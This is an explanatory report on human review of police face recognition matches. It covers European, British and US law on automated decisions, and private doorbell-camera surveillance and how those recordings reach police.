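The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI, presumably to test whether they stick to their judgement. It also wants a written test plan with a sample size, a target accuracy and a tolerance for error. It leaves those numbers to the organisation, so a force could set a target it already meets.

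Very short review times are a useful warning sign. A reviewer who approves each arrest in four seconds can't be weighing much evidence, although a slow review can fail too. Auditors should also read a sample of approvals. Sampling can't replace the review itself because, as the EDPS points out, it finds errors after the decision has taken effect and doesn't help people whose cases aren't picked.

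### The case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that the approach is mistaken. He argues that people can't reliably do what the policies ask, even with training or explanations, and that the promise of oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to buy. Officials can then blame the operator when the system goes wrong, while still praising the technology.

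He gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested after a false face match. The technology companies blamed the investigators, the police chief complained of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the force disciplined two officers. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies had put it into use.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it, using experiments first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who will use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could start. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology.

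The demand for proof is reasonable, because a promise of human review doesn't show that the review works. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A laboratory test can't reproduce the conditions of a Friday night shift, so testing with planted cases has to continue after approval. Green also wants continued monitoring, but he objects to face recognition even when it is accurate, because of the surveillance it makes possible. Human review can't resolve that objection, since even a perfect check would only make the surveillance more precise.

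Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, but their control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, and the indicator they used instead was misleading.

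A face match operator with a few seconds, a poor picture and a queue of alerts is in much the same position. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly concludes that failures in computer systems in general are often outside the reviewer's control, and warns against making the reviewer a scapegoat. Recording who chose the threshold, the staffing and the time limit would help an inquiry reach those people too. Reviewers should still answer for what they did control. The investigator in Dillon's case, for example, chose what to put in the warrant application.

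Crootof and colleagues accept much of this criticism but think that lawmakers can do better if they first decide what the human is for. They list nine possible roles:

- correcting errors
- keeping the system safe when it fails
- giving reasons
- respecting the dignity of the person affected
- bearing responsibility
- standing in as a sign that human values count
- slowing the process down
- preserving a job
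- helping users deal with the machine

The purposes of human review can conflict. A reviewer whose job is to slow the process down will look like a bad employee if managers measure cases per hour, and a reviewer kept on mainly to bear responsibility can fill that role without being good at comparing faces.

For police face recognition, they take correcting errors as the human reviewer's most likely role and work out what it requires. They say the government should buy only systems that meet an accuracy standard and that designers have tested with human reviewers. The law should set requirements for the reviewers' training and independence, and reviewers should have a way to report on the system's performance. These measures answer Elish's concerns better than Green's. They doubt that a reviewer would make the police more accountable or do anything about racism, and say adding one could amount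 to "ethics washing".

### Could a second AI do the checking?

If people are weak reviewers, a second AI looks attractive. Software doesn't get tired, doesn't need seniority to block a chief inspector's request, and can compare two faces without being given the first system's answer.

General-purpose models that can read images were bad at matching faces in early 2026. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested nine of them on pairs of faces, setting each to reject true pairs at the same rate as it accepted false ones. At that setting, one model was wrong 16% of the time and two others over 30%, compared with 50% for guessing. FaceLLM did far better, recognising 98% of true pairs while accepting 10% of false ones. Most of the nine were small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current systems, which may be much stronger.

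Two AI systems can share errors just as two people can, so accuracy isn't the only obstacle. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models that were individually accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false.

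Choosing models from different families helped surprisingly little. With one method of reading the models' judgements, it lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Adding more judges may not help either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models together carried about as much information as two independent votes. These experiments all used text, but a very close lookalike will probably fool two different face matchers, because both measure resemblance.

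An AI might be more useful for reviewing the case file than for examining the face. It could compare a draft warrant application with everything the police have collected and list what the draft omits. In Dillon's case, that list would have included the 300 miles, the plate search and the scar. It could also search for evidence against the match, which investigators seem to neglect. The AI would need testing too, because *Trusting the Tool* raises the possibility that an AI auditor would rely too much on another program's assurances, much as people do. An officer may also treat an empty list as clearance.

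### A specification for a police face match

The table below puts the parts in order for a retrospective search, from the still image to the arrest. The sequence is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole. If someone is in immediate danger, officers can take a provisional measure after the second step.

| Step | Who | What they do | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Investigator | Submits the best original frame, never a photograph of a screen or of a lookalike; the system logs the search | A blurred or half-hidden face |
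| 2. First look | Reviewer who knows nothing about the case | Notes the visible features, then compares shuffled candidates without scores | No clear match |
| 3. Second look | Another reviewer, working separately | Does the same and records a verdict before any discussion | Either reviewer says "no" or "unsure" |
| 4. Lead | Investigator | Receives the match, both sets of reasons and a notice that it can't justify an arrest | Nobody pursues it before it expires |
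| 5. Corroboration | Investigator | Looks for evidence for and against that doesn't depend on the face | Nothing independent links the suspect to the crime, or contrary evidence remains unexplained |
| 6. Approval | Supervisor outside the investigation, then a judge if the law requires a warrant | Reads the full file, including the other candidates and whatever points away from the suspect | Either refuses |
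| 7. Departure | Arresting officer | Opens the live record just before leaving | Any status except "approved", or no connection |
| 8. Arrest | Arresting officer and custody staff | Tell the suspect that a face match led to him and how to contest it; someone outside the team checks his account within a day | The account holds up; police release him and correct every copy of the record |
| 9. Follow-up | The force | Records the outcome and publishes the results of planted tests | Reviewers miss the published standard; searches pause |

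Going by the ACLU's account, this check would have stopped Dillon's arrest at the first step, because the officer had photographed a screen. If it hadn't, the fifth step should have stopped it, because only his face linked him to the restaurant.

Having two people review every possible match would take roughly 45 full-time staff for the whole of Britain, although the usual complaint about such a procedure is its cost. This estimate assumes that each reviewer spends ten minutes on each of the roughly 216,000 British searches a year that return a possible match, which comes to about 72,000 hours. Corroboration would take much longer per case, but only the minority of matches that both reviewers accept would need it, and the police should be investigating those anyway.

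## Laws that require a human decision

The nine-step check is only a proposal, and no law in Europe or the United States requires all of it. Several laws require parts of it, such as a decision by a person, a second reviewer, or evidence beyond the match. These requirements usually depend on whether a computer decided alone or whether the decision had legal consequences, and rarely on whether the action could be undone.

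### Decisions that software makes alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers companies and most public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan is the standard example. Article 22 might also cover an automatic shop door that locks out everyone on a watchlist, if a court considered the exclusion serious enough, which could depend on whether there was a similar shop nearby.

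The article has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human step in.

The GDPR treats face recognition more strictly because it classes biometric data that identify people as sensitive, so a contract is not enough. Walking past a camera is not explicit consent, so the shop with the automatic door would need a law that permitted face recognition for reasons of substantial public interest.

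Someone who is wrongly locked out can complain to the data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation. The authority can fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But where an exception applies, a human might not step in until after the decision has taken effect. That delay is tolerable for a refused loan, because the lender can still grant it a week later.

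Police and prosecutors come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, which each member state implements through its own legislation. Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. The person's consent is not enough. The remedies are again a complaint, a court case and compensation.

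An arrest decided by software alone would therefore be unlawful unless a specific law allowed it. In practice an officer always makes the arrest, so the police can nearly always argue that a person made the decision.

### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 weakens that argument. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. The company told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept secret how much weight it gave each factor. It argued that it had made no decision, because the lender had refused the loan.

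The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise SCHUFA would escape Article 22 because it hadn't refused the loan, and the lender couldn't explain a score whose workings it didn't know. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

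The same reasoning could apply to a company that sends facial recognition alerts to shops. If a guard throws out everyone the software flags without checking anything else, the alert may itself count as the decision, and the guard's involvement wouldn't take it outside Article 22. This is an inference, since the case concerned only credit scores.

It would also be hard to prove, because a guard's agreement rate can't show how carefully he checks alerts, and most shops don't test how their guards respond to wrong ones.

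### Individual re-examination before any adverse measure

Two other rulings by the same court are closer to the procedure for a face match. In the first, *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a French digital rights group of that name challenged a French surveillance law. The law could require telecoms companies to run automated analysis on all their users' traffic and location data to look for signs of terrorism.

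The judges allowed this only while a country faced a serious threat to national security, and only if a court or an independent authority could review it. Because such analysis always has some margin of error, they also required a person to re-examine every positive result individually, by non-automated means, before the authorities take any measure that adversely affects someone.

The judges gave real-time collection of that person's communications data as an example of such a measure. They therefore required the check even before closer surveillance, which the person may never notice and which comes well before an arrest.

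In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human rights group challenged the collection of passenger name records, the details that airlines hold about each booking. An EU directive lets police units compare these records with databases and lists of suspicious characteristics, and it already required a person to check every match. The judges cited European Commission figures showing that in 2018 and 2019 these checks found at least five out of six people the software flagged to be wrong matches.

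The figure comes from the reviewers' verdicts, so it leaves out any wrong match they accepted and counts any correct match they rejected as an error. Even so, if police had acted on every match, they would have wrongly troubled about five people for each one the reviewers considered worth pursuing.

The judges then set out what a review has to involve:

- Member states must give reviewers clear and precise criteria, so that they decide consistently and don't discriminate.
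- Reviewers must keep records that allow someone else to check their work.
- If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must follow the reviewer.
- The software may not change its own criteria by machine learning without human control, partly because the reviewer might then be unable to tell why it had flagged someone.
- A court that hears a challenge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and so must the person concerned, except where that would threaten national security.

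These conditions go much further than Article 22 because they make no exception for consent or contracts and require the review to come first. National courts must set aside any domestic law that conflicts with the conditions, and anyone harmed can sue the state.

Both cases concerned mass analysis of records about people who were mostly not suspected of anything. Scanning a crowd with a live camera is very similar. Searching for one thief's face is less so, although it also compares a suspect with many people who had nothing to do with the crime. The reason the judges gave in 2020, that automated analysis makes mistakes, applies equally to both uses. The ban on self-learning criteria probably doesn't cover a face matcher that is trained beforehand and stays fixed while the police use it.

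### The AI Act and its two-person check

The EU's AI Act, which legislators adopted in 2024, contains three rules written specifically for biometric identification.

| Provision | What it covers | What people must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(3) | Live identification by police in public places | A court or independent authority approves each use; nobody takes a decision with an adverse legal effect on the output alone | 2 February 2025 |
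| Article 14(5) | Remote biometric identification, live or retrospective, by police or private users | Two competent people separately verify and confirm the match before any action or decision | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(10) | Retrospective identification in a search for a suspect or a convicted person | A court or administrative authority approves the use; police take no decision with an adverse legal effect on the output alone | 2 December 2027 |

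The first of these is on the Act's list of banned practices. Police may use live identification in public only to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. The member state must also have passed a law that allows it. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results. A breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, though each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

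The two-person check in Article 14(5) is the strictest human review in any of these laws. Both reviewers must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The duty falls first on the manufacturer, who must design the system so that customers can carry out the check. According to the Act's preamble, the system's operator can be one of the two reviewers, and automatically logging both verifications may be enough.

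"Separately" is a useful word in this rule, but the article doesn't expressly require the two to work without seeing each other's answers.

A large exception covers police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which don't need two reviewers where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. A parliament can therefore exempt its police from the rule, but not a shop.

Article 26(10) also has an exception that covers much ordinary detective work. Police don't need approval for the initial identification of a possible suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. In the whisky case, a search using the still image from the shop would probably qualify. Otherwise, police must request approval in advance or within 48 hours. In either case, they can't make a decision with an adverse legal effect, such as an arrest, based only on the system's output.

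The last two rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them along with the rest of the Act's duties for systems of this type. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the change, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then come under the duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified.

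A police force that buys face matching software in 2027 and leaves it unchanged could have until August 2030 to introduce the two-person check, and a shop that does the same might never have to introduce it. This seems perverse, because it rewards keeping an old system, and older face matchers tend to make more mistakes.

The postponement matters less for decisions that software makes alone, because the Law Enforcement Directive already prohibits those. It does delay the requirements for a second reviewer and for approval of some retrospective searches. Fines for breaking these two rules can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Act lets anyone complain to the national authority that supervises the market, but it contains no right to compensation, so a person wrongly identified would have to claim under data protection or national law.

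### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The EU also considered loosening the GDPR while it was postponing the AI Act's duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus package, which would have changed Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which decisions may be fully automated. A company could have claimed that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it just as well.

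The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, deleted the Commission's amendment in their first draft of February 2026 and left Article 22 as it was, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had warned that the amendment would make automated decisions easier to justify in contracts.

The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. By then, the disputes were mainly about cookies, AI training and the treatment of pseudonymised data (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The governments kept the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Neither account reports that the amendment to Article 22 was revived, so the amendment probably remains deleted.

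The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. They could still return to the Commission's version. The current Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

A less prominent change in the February draft would let organisations refuse a request for access to personal data if they could demonstrate that the person had an "abusive intention". This could also affect people whom a system has wrongly flagged, because such requests are often the only way to discover that there was an alert. EDRi wants the text to state that a broad or exploratory request isn't abusive, because people can't know in advance what an organisation holds about them.

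### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The rules apply to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, and for police decisions that effect must be adverse.

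The Act also lets companies use software to make most significant decisions, provided they inform the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. The old prohibition now applies mainly to decisions based on sensitive data, which includes face templates. A British shop still can't simply let a face-recognition watchlist control its door, but it has more freedom to automate its response to an alert based on purchase records.

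Unlike shops, police may withhold the information and the chance to object if providing them would, for example, obstruct an investigation. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, and that person's involvement must be meaningful. This is sensible for a frozen account, but after an arrest the review might come too late to save the suspect's job.

The Act also allows ministers to specify by regulation when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. They could use this power to require independent evidence, or to approve a procedure in which an officer glances at two pictures. People who think an organisation has broken the rules can go to court or complain to the regulator, which can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover.

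If officers always make the decision, as the Home Office maintains, these rules do not cover police face recognition. But other legal duties still apply. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled on a case that Ed Bridges had brought against South Wales Police over live face recognition. The force argued that an officer checked each alert. The judges welcomed the check but observed that people also make mistakes in identification. They held that the force had breached its equality duty by failing to find out whether the software was biased.

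The police biometrics law that the Home Office announced in November 2026 could set out exactly what an officer must check before acting on a match. The plan includes a watchdog. Until Parliament passes the law, British police work under general data protection, human rights and equality law, and their own policies.

### Probable cause and *Osorio v. Kilmer*

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22. Suspects depend mainly on the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Police need probable cause for an arrest, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. A brief street stop needs only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard. These rules restrict the government, so they don't apply when a shop's own staff throw out a customer.

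If officers apply for a warrant, a judge decides whether the facts justify one. Officers can arrest someone in public without a warrant, but a judge must then normally assess the grounds within 48 hours. A person arrested without probable cause can sue the officer for damages, and a court may exclude evidence the police found through the arrest.

Two rules make it harder to sue officers. A warrant usually protects the officer who obtained it, unless he misled the judge or the grounds were so weak that any competent officer would have noticed. Qualified immunity also protects officers from liability unless they violated a right that was already clearly established.

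Alain Vizcay Osorio has got past both so far. Police in Kentucky arrested and jailed him in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when the cheque was presented. He then sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the Florence Police Department, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, describes the ruling that followed.

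Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied only on a face recognition match and didn't adequately verify who the man was. According to the complaint, the department's policy treats a match as an investigative lead that can't establish identity by itself. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and argued that any misconduct didn't violate clearly established law.

On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage, so a detective can't avoid a lawsuit simply because the technology is new.

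The warrant didn't protect Kilmer either. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued it if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. This part of the ruling may prove as important as the first, because it means an officer can't use a warrant to make up for a weak identification if the judge never learned how weak it was.

When a defendant asks for a dismissal, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so Osorio still has to prove them. Kilmer can raise immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence, and he can appeal the refusal immediately. The ruling does not bind other courts, although lawyers elsewhere will cite it.

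Meredith's phrase "conclusion by AI" slightly overstates the software's role. A face search only ranks pictures, so if Osorio's account is right, the detective drew the conclusion himself. The constitutional problem is the same, because he would have had no other fact to support that conclusion.

The ruling probably has little bearing on live face recognition. If someone on a watchlist is already wanted on a valid arrest warrant, the police have grounds for the arrest, and the only question is whether they have found the right person. In *Hill v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court excused officers who had grounds to arrest one man and reasonably mistook another for him. An officer who arrests the wrong person after a live alert could rely on that case if the mistake was reasonable.

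### What counts as corroboration

Cases under *Osorio* will be harder when the police have something besides the match. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023, and she spent ten hours in jail. Police admitted she was the wrong suspect. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed her suit against the officer, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

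The carjacking victim had picked Woodruff's photograph from a lineup. That may be the main difference between her case and Osorio's, but it is a weak one because the match led to the lineup, as it did in Dillon's case. A judge who counts such a lineup as independent evidence can find probable cause when the match is really the only evidence.

In an Ohio murder case, police searched for a face with Clearview, a service that compares photographs with pictures from the internet. A detective testified that a man in a shop's security footage had the same build, hair, clothing and walk as the killer. As in Woodruff's case, the additional evidence was somebody's impression that two people looked alike. The judge still held that the match didn't amount to probable cause for a search warrant, according to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*, and prosecutors appealed.

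The Detroit settlement of June 2024 deals with this problem. It ended a suit by Robert Williams, whom the police had arrested over stolen watches after a false face recognition match. Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result or on a lineup that directly follows one. They also can't hold such a lineup unless independent and reliable evidence already links the person to the crime. Under this rule, police could not have held the lineup that led to Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida.

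The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit every case since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. It paid Williams $300,000. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, but only against Detroit. The obligations could lapse in 2028 unless the city keeps them as policy.

### State rules on face matches

A Washington State law that took effect in 2021 is wider. It applies when a state or local agency uses face recognition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on housing, jobs, benefits or criminal justice. The agency must ensure that these decisions are "subject to meaningful human review", and must test the system in operational conditions before using it this way. Some systems at airports and seaports are exempt.

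The statute defines meaningful review as review by one or more people who have been trained in the system's limits and have the authority to change the decision. The definition doesn't mention how long they spend on the review, what else they read or whether they ever disagree with the software.

A separate section prevents the police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause, though they may combine it with other evidence. The police must also tell a defendant before trial that they used face recognition, which gives the defence a chance to challenge the match. The statute does not expressly create a right to sue over a careless review.

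Maryland's 2024 law is more specific about evidence. A face match can't be the only basis for probable cause, and the police must also have evidence they obtained independently. In New Jersey, a committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. ID Tech compares the bill with the Florence police policy, which treats a match only as a lead. If the bill becomes law, its value will depend on whether a lineup built from the match counts as other evidence.

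### Would a reviewer who approves everything be enough?

A useful test of these rules is whether the guard who presses the button for every alert would satisfy them. He sees each alert and nothing happens until he approves it, but he doesn't weigh the evidence. The answers below are partly interpretation, because courts have applied few of these provisions to face recognition.

| Rule | Would his approval satisfy it? | Can the human check come after the action? |
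|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, if the regulator finds out how he works | Yes, where an exception applies |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Probably not, for the same reason | Yes, where a law allows the automated decision |
| EU rulings of 2020 and 2022 | No; someone must re-examine each match individually | No |
| AI Act, Articles 5(3) and 26(10) | Uncertain; the Act doesn't define "solely" | No |
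| AI Act, Article 14(5) | No, but two such guards would produce a perfect log | No |
| UK Act of 2025 | No, unless ministers define his job as meaningful | Yes |
| Fourth Amendment | No; he adds no evidence | The officer needs grounds first; a judge may assess them later |
| Detroit settlement | No; independent evidence is required | No |
| Washington State, review rule | Possibly, if he has the training and the authority | Unclear |

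Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Under SCHUFA, Article 22 also applies when a guard approves every alert, because the guard plainly draws strongly on the alert.

However, a guard can fail the legal test without anyone noticing. His approvals look the same in a log as a careful colleague's, and a person whose match he wrongly approved may never learn that there was an alert. The American rules on evidence are easier to enforce, because a judge can see from a warrant application whether it contains evidence besides the match, such as a receipt or a phone record, but not how carefully a reviewer compared two faces.

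But those rules protect people only against arrests and searches, while Article 22 can cover a benefits decision, a rejected job application or, in a serious enough case, a ban from a shop. None of the European laws helps much against the woman who names a supposed thief online, partly because the household exemption removes some private activity from data protection law. Probable cause doesn't help much either, because she isn't the police.

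Almost none of these laws depends on whether an action can be undone. Legal effect is a poor substitute for that test, since a parking fine has a legal effect and the authority can still refund it the next day. The 2018 guidelines come closest, because they list a prolonged or permanent impact as one sign that a decision significantly affects someone. But that sign only helps decide whether Article 22 applies. Once it does, a permanent harm doesn't require a more careful review than a temporary one.

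The AI Act's two-person check allows "no action or decision" without confirmation. Read literally, this would require a second person to look at the picture before station staff could briefly hold a train after an alert about a missing child. Holding the train is easily reversed, and waiting could be disastrous. Yet the only authorities that a legislature may excuse from the second reviewer are those that arrest and deport people. The Act also does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it requires no human check before a lethal strike.

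## How private people monitor one another and how their recordings reach the police

Homeowners who watch the street through a doorbell camera rarely answer to anyone, while police and shops that act on a face match may have to answer to a regulator or a judge. Parks Associates, a market research firm, estimates that 27% of US households with internet access, or about 33 million homes, have a video doorbell. PetaPixel's *39% of Americans Now Have a Video Doorbell at Home* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 adults that found a share of 39%, or about 48 million homes on the same base. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the two surveys probably reached different kinds of people.

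Ring, which Amazon owns, leads the market. Its founder, Jamie Siminoff, says it has over 100 million cameras deployed worldwide, according to TBPN Digest's *Ring founder Jamie Siminoff* (2026). Many homes have several cameras, and the total may include some that owners have since thrown away.

### What the devices record

| Means | What it captures | Who can notice | Where the data go |
|---|---|---|---|
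| Doorbell camera | Video and sound of callers and passers-by, sometimes face templates | Callers who recognise the device; people across the street may not | The owner's phone and usually the maker's servers |
| Neighbourhood app | Clips, photographs and warnings that users post | Other users; the person shown may never hear of it | The app company, nearby users and sometimes the police |
| Smart glasses | Roughly what the wearer sees and hears | People close enough to see a recording light | The wearer's phone, and the maker if the wearer uses its online services |
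| Location tracker | The movements of a bag, a car or a person | Someone who finds it, or whose phone warns them about it | The account of whoever set it up |
| Monitoring software on a partner's phone | Messages, calls, photographs and location | Often nobody, because it runs out of sight | The person who installed it and the software company |
| Public face search | Online pictures of similar faces | Almost never the person in the picture | The search company and the person searching |

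Doorbells increasingly collect biometric data as well as video. According to Hale (2026), in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*, Ring's Familiar Faces feature can store the facial biometrics of anyone who comes into view. A class action filed in June 2026 alleges that Ring does this without visitors' agreement. No court has decided the claim yet, but a homeowner who switches the feature on can't consent for visitors such as the postman.

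Cameras are also moving indoors. Ring has announced a small drone that films as it flies preset paths around the house. Guariglia and Budington (2026) oppose it in *Amazon Ring's New Indoor Surveillance Drone Is Not Compatible with Privacy*.

Apps let people share their recordings with others nearby. Ring's app, Neighbors, had more than 10 million users in 2020. Brayne, Lageson and Levy (2023) report in *Surveillance deputies* that people who bought a Ring doorbell were automatically enrolled in Neighbors and could see posts from up to five miles away. Citizen, which alerts users to nearby emergency calls, started in New York in 2016 under the name Vigilante and had over 7 million users in 2020. Wilmot (2026) explains in *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates* that Ring added free local alerts in September 2026, which people can use without owning a Ring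 device.

Doorbell cameras mostly record strangers for a few seconds each, but people who use trackers and phone software usually know their target. Logan notes in *Citizen Searches and the Duty to Report* that some trackers are the size of a US quarter and can follow a person for long periods. A tracker in a partner's car can reveal where she works, whom she visits and which lawyer she has seen.

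### From a doorbell clip to an accusation

Private monitoring can involve recording a person, identifying them, publishing the recording, and acting on what it seems to show. These four acts needn't happen in that order, and different people may carry them out.

In an invented example, Maria's doorbell records a young man taking a box from her porch at ten past three. She posts the clip in a neighbourhood app, captioned "parcel thief". One neighbour thinks he looks like Daniel, who used to mow her lawn. Another uploads a still to a face search site, finds Daniel on a football club's page and adds his full name to the post. By evening, somebody has sent the post to the café where Daniel works, and the manager has cancelled his shifts.

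The next morning Maria learns that Daniel also drives for a courier. He had left the box at the wrong house and gone back for it, so there was no theft. A perfect face search would not have prevented the mistake, because the recording was accurate and the neighbours had identified the right man.

Maria deletes her post, but she can't delete other people's copies. The café can give the man back his shifts, but perhaps not the wages he has missed. None of them thinks it is their job to check. Maria may feel that she only posted a clip, the neighbour that he only supplied a name, and the manager that she only reacted to a complaint.

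Calling the courier before posting would have settled the matter. Maria could have undone nearly everything until somebody published Daniel's name beside the word "thief".

The crime-alert app Citizen misidentified a man as an arson suspect, and Brayne and colleagues suggest that a $30,000 reward for information may have encouraged the mistake.

### Evidence of benefit and harm

Private cameras sometimes help solve crimes. Ring (2026) describes the investigation of a shooting near Brown University in December 2025. Police in Providence, Rhode Island, asked residents for footage, and within hours seven neighbours had sent 168 videos. One video led police to a new witness, who helped them identify the suspect's car.

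This account of the benefit is plausible, but it comes from the company that sells the cameras, which naturally chose a success. A single case also can't show whether the police would have found the witness anyway. Ring publishes every police request, so researchers could count them and follow up each investigation. They would still need to compare these investigations with similar ones without requests, since police may ask for footage mainly in serious crimes that already get more attention.

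Evidence on crime prevention is better for cameras run by public bodies. A 2019 review by Piza, Welsh and colleagues pooled 40 years of evaluations comparing places with and without CCTV. Crime fell by about 13% more in places with cameras, and the effect was clearest in car parks. The result is only a rough guide to doorbell cameras, which cover a porch and may have nobody watching the picture.

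The evidence of harm is also uneven. Brayne and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt which found that users of Nextdoor, a neighbourhood network, were more likely to report Black people than white people as suspicious, regardless of what those people were doing. They cite similar findings about an app that let train passengers in San Francisco alert the transport police. But they didn't systematically sample the published research, news reports and court cases they drew on, so their examples establish that profiling happens but not how often. They also say there is not yet a substantial body of evidence on how this kind of surveillance affects inequality.

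People also use these tools against those they know. In research on abuse between partners, Freed and colleagues found that abusers threatened to report a partner's immigration status to keep control of her. A US government hotline for crimes by immigrants received calls about former wives, business rivals and a woman accused of luring customers from a ballroom dance studio. Those calls show that people bring private quarrels to a reporting system, though not how many doorbell owners act out of spite.

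The device's maker can also be a threat. TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new privacy-focused encryption* (2026) describes a $5.8 million settlement between Amazon and the US Federal Trade Commission in 2023. The regulator said that a former Ring employee had watched thousands of videos belonging to female customers, and that hackers had got into about 55,000 American accounts. Amazon denied breaking the law.

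Solved crimes are easier to count than false suspicions. Detectives can note in the case file that they found a car on a doorbell clip, but a man may never learn that his neighbours stopped greeting him because they wrongly suspected him.

### Ring's request tools

An owner can volunteer a doorbell recording to the police, or the police can get it through a request, a live connection, or a warrant. Ring has mostly built tools that let police request recordings.

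In Ring's earlier system, an officer drew a box on a map, and the software sent a request to every Ring user inside it. Ring suggested wording to police that would persuade owners to agree, according to research that Brayne and colleagues cite. Ring's *Fact Sheet Neighbors Public Safety Service* (2020) states that officers couldn't see who had received a request or declined it.

Ring closed this tool in January 2024. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the change a victory in a long fight, but it pointed out that police could still approach owners directly and advised owners to ask for a warrant (EFF, 2024).

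Within two years the tool was back in a new form, called Community Requests. In April 2025 Ring announced a partnership with Axon, which sells body cameras and evidence storage to police, and it began to introduce Community Requests that September (Ring, 2025). Police can't use Community Requests to open people's cameras, because each owner chooses which clips to send. Black Enterprise's *Ring Changes Course, Will Allow Law Enforcement Access To Personal Camera Footage* makes it sound as if they could.

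Ring's *Community Request* page describes how police ask camera owners for recordings. The police name the type of incident, the time period and the area, and Ring's moderators check the request before publishing it. Owners have 60 days to respond, and can ignore the request or turn such requests off. The police don't learn who ignored it. When an owner shares a clip, the investigator also automatically receives the owner's home and email addresses.

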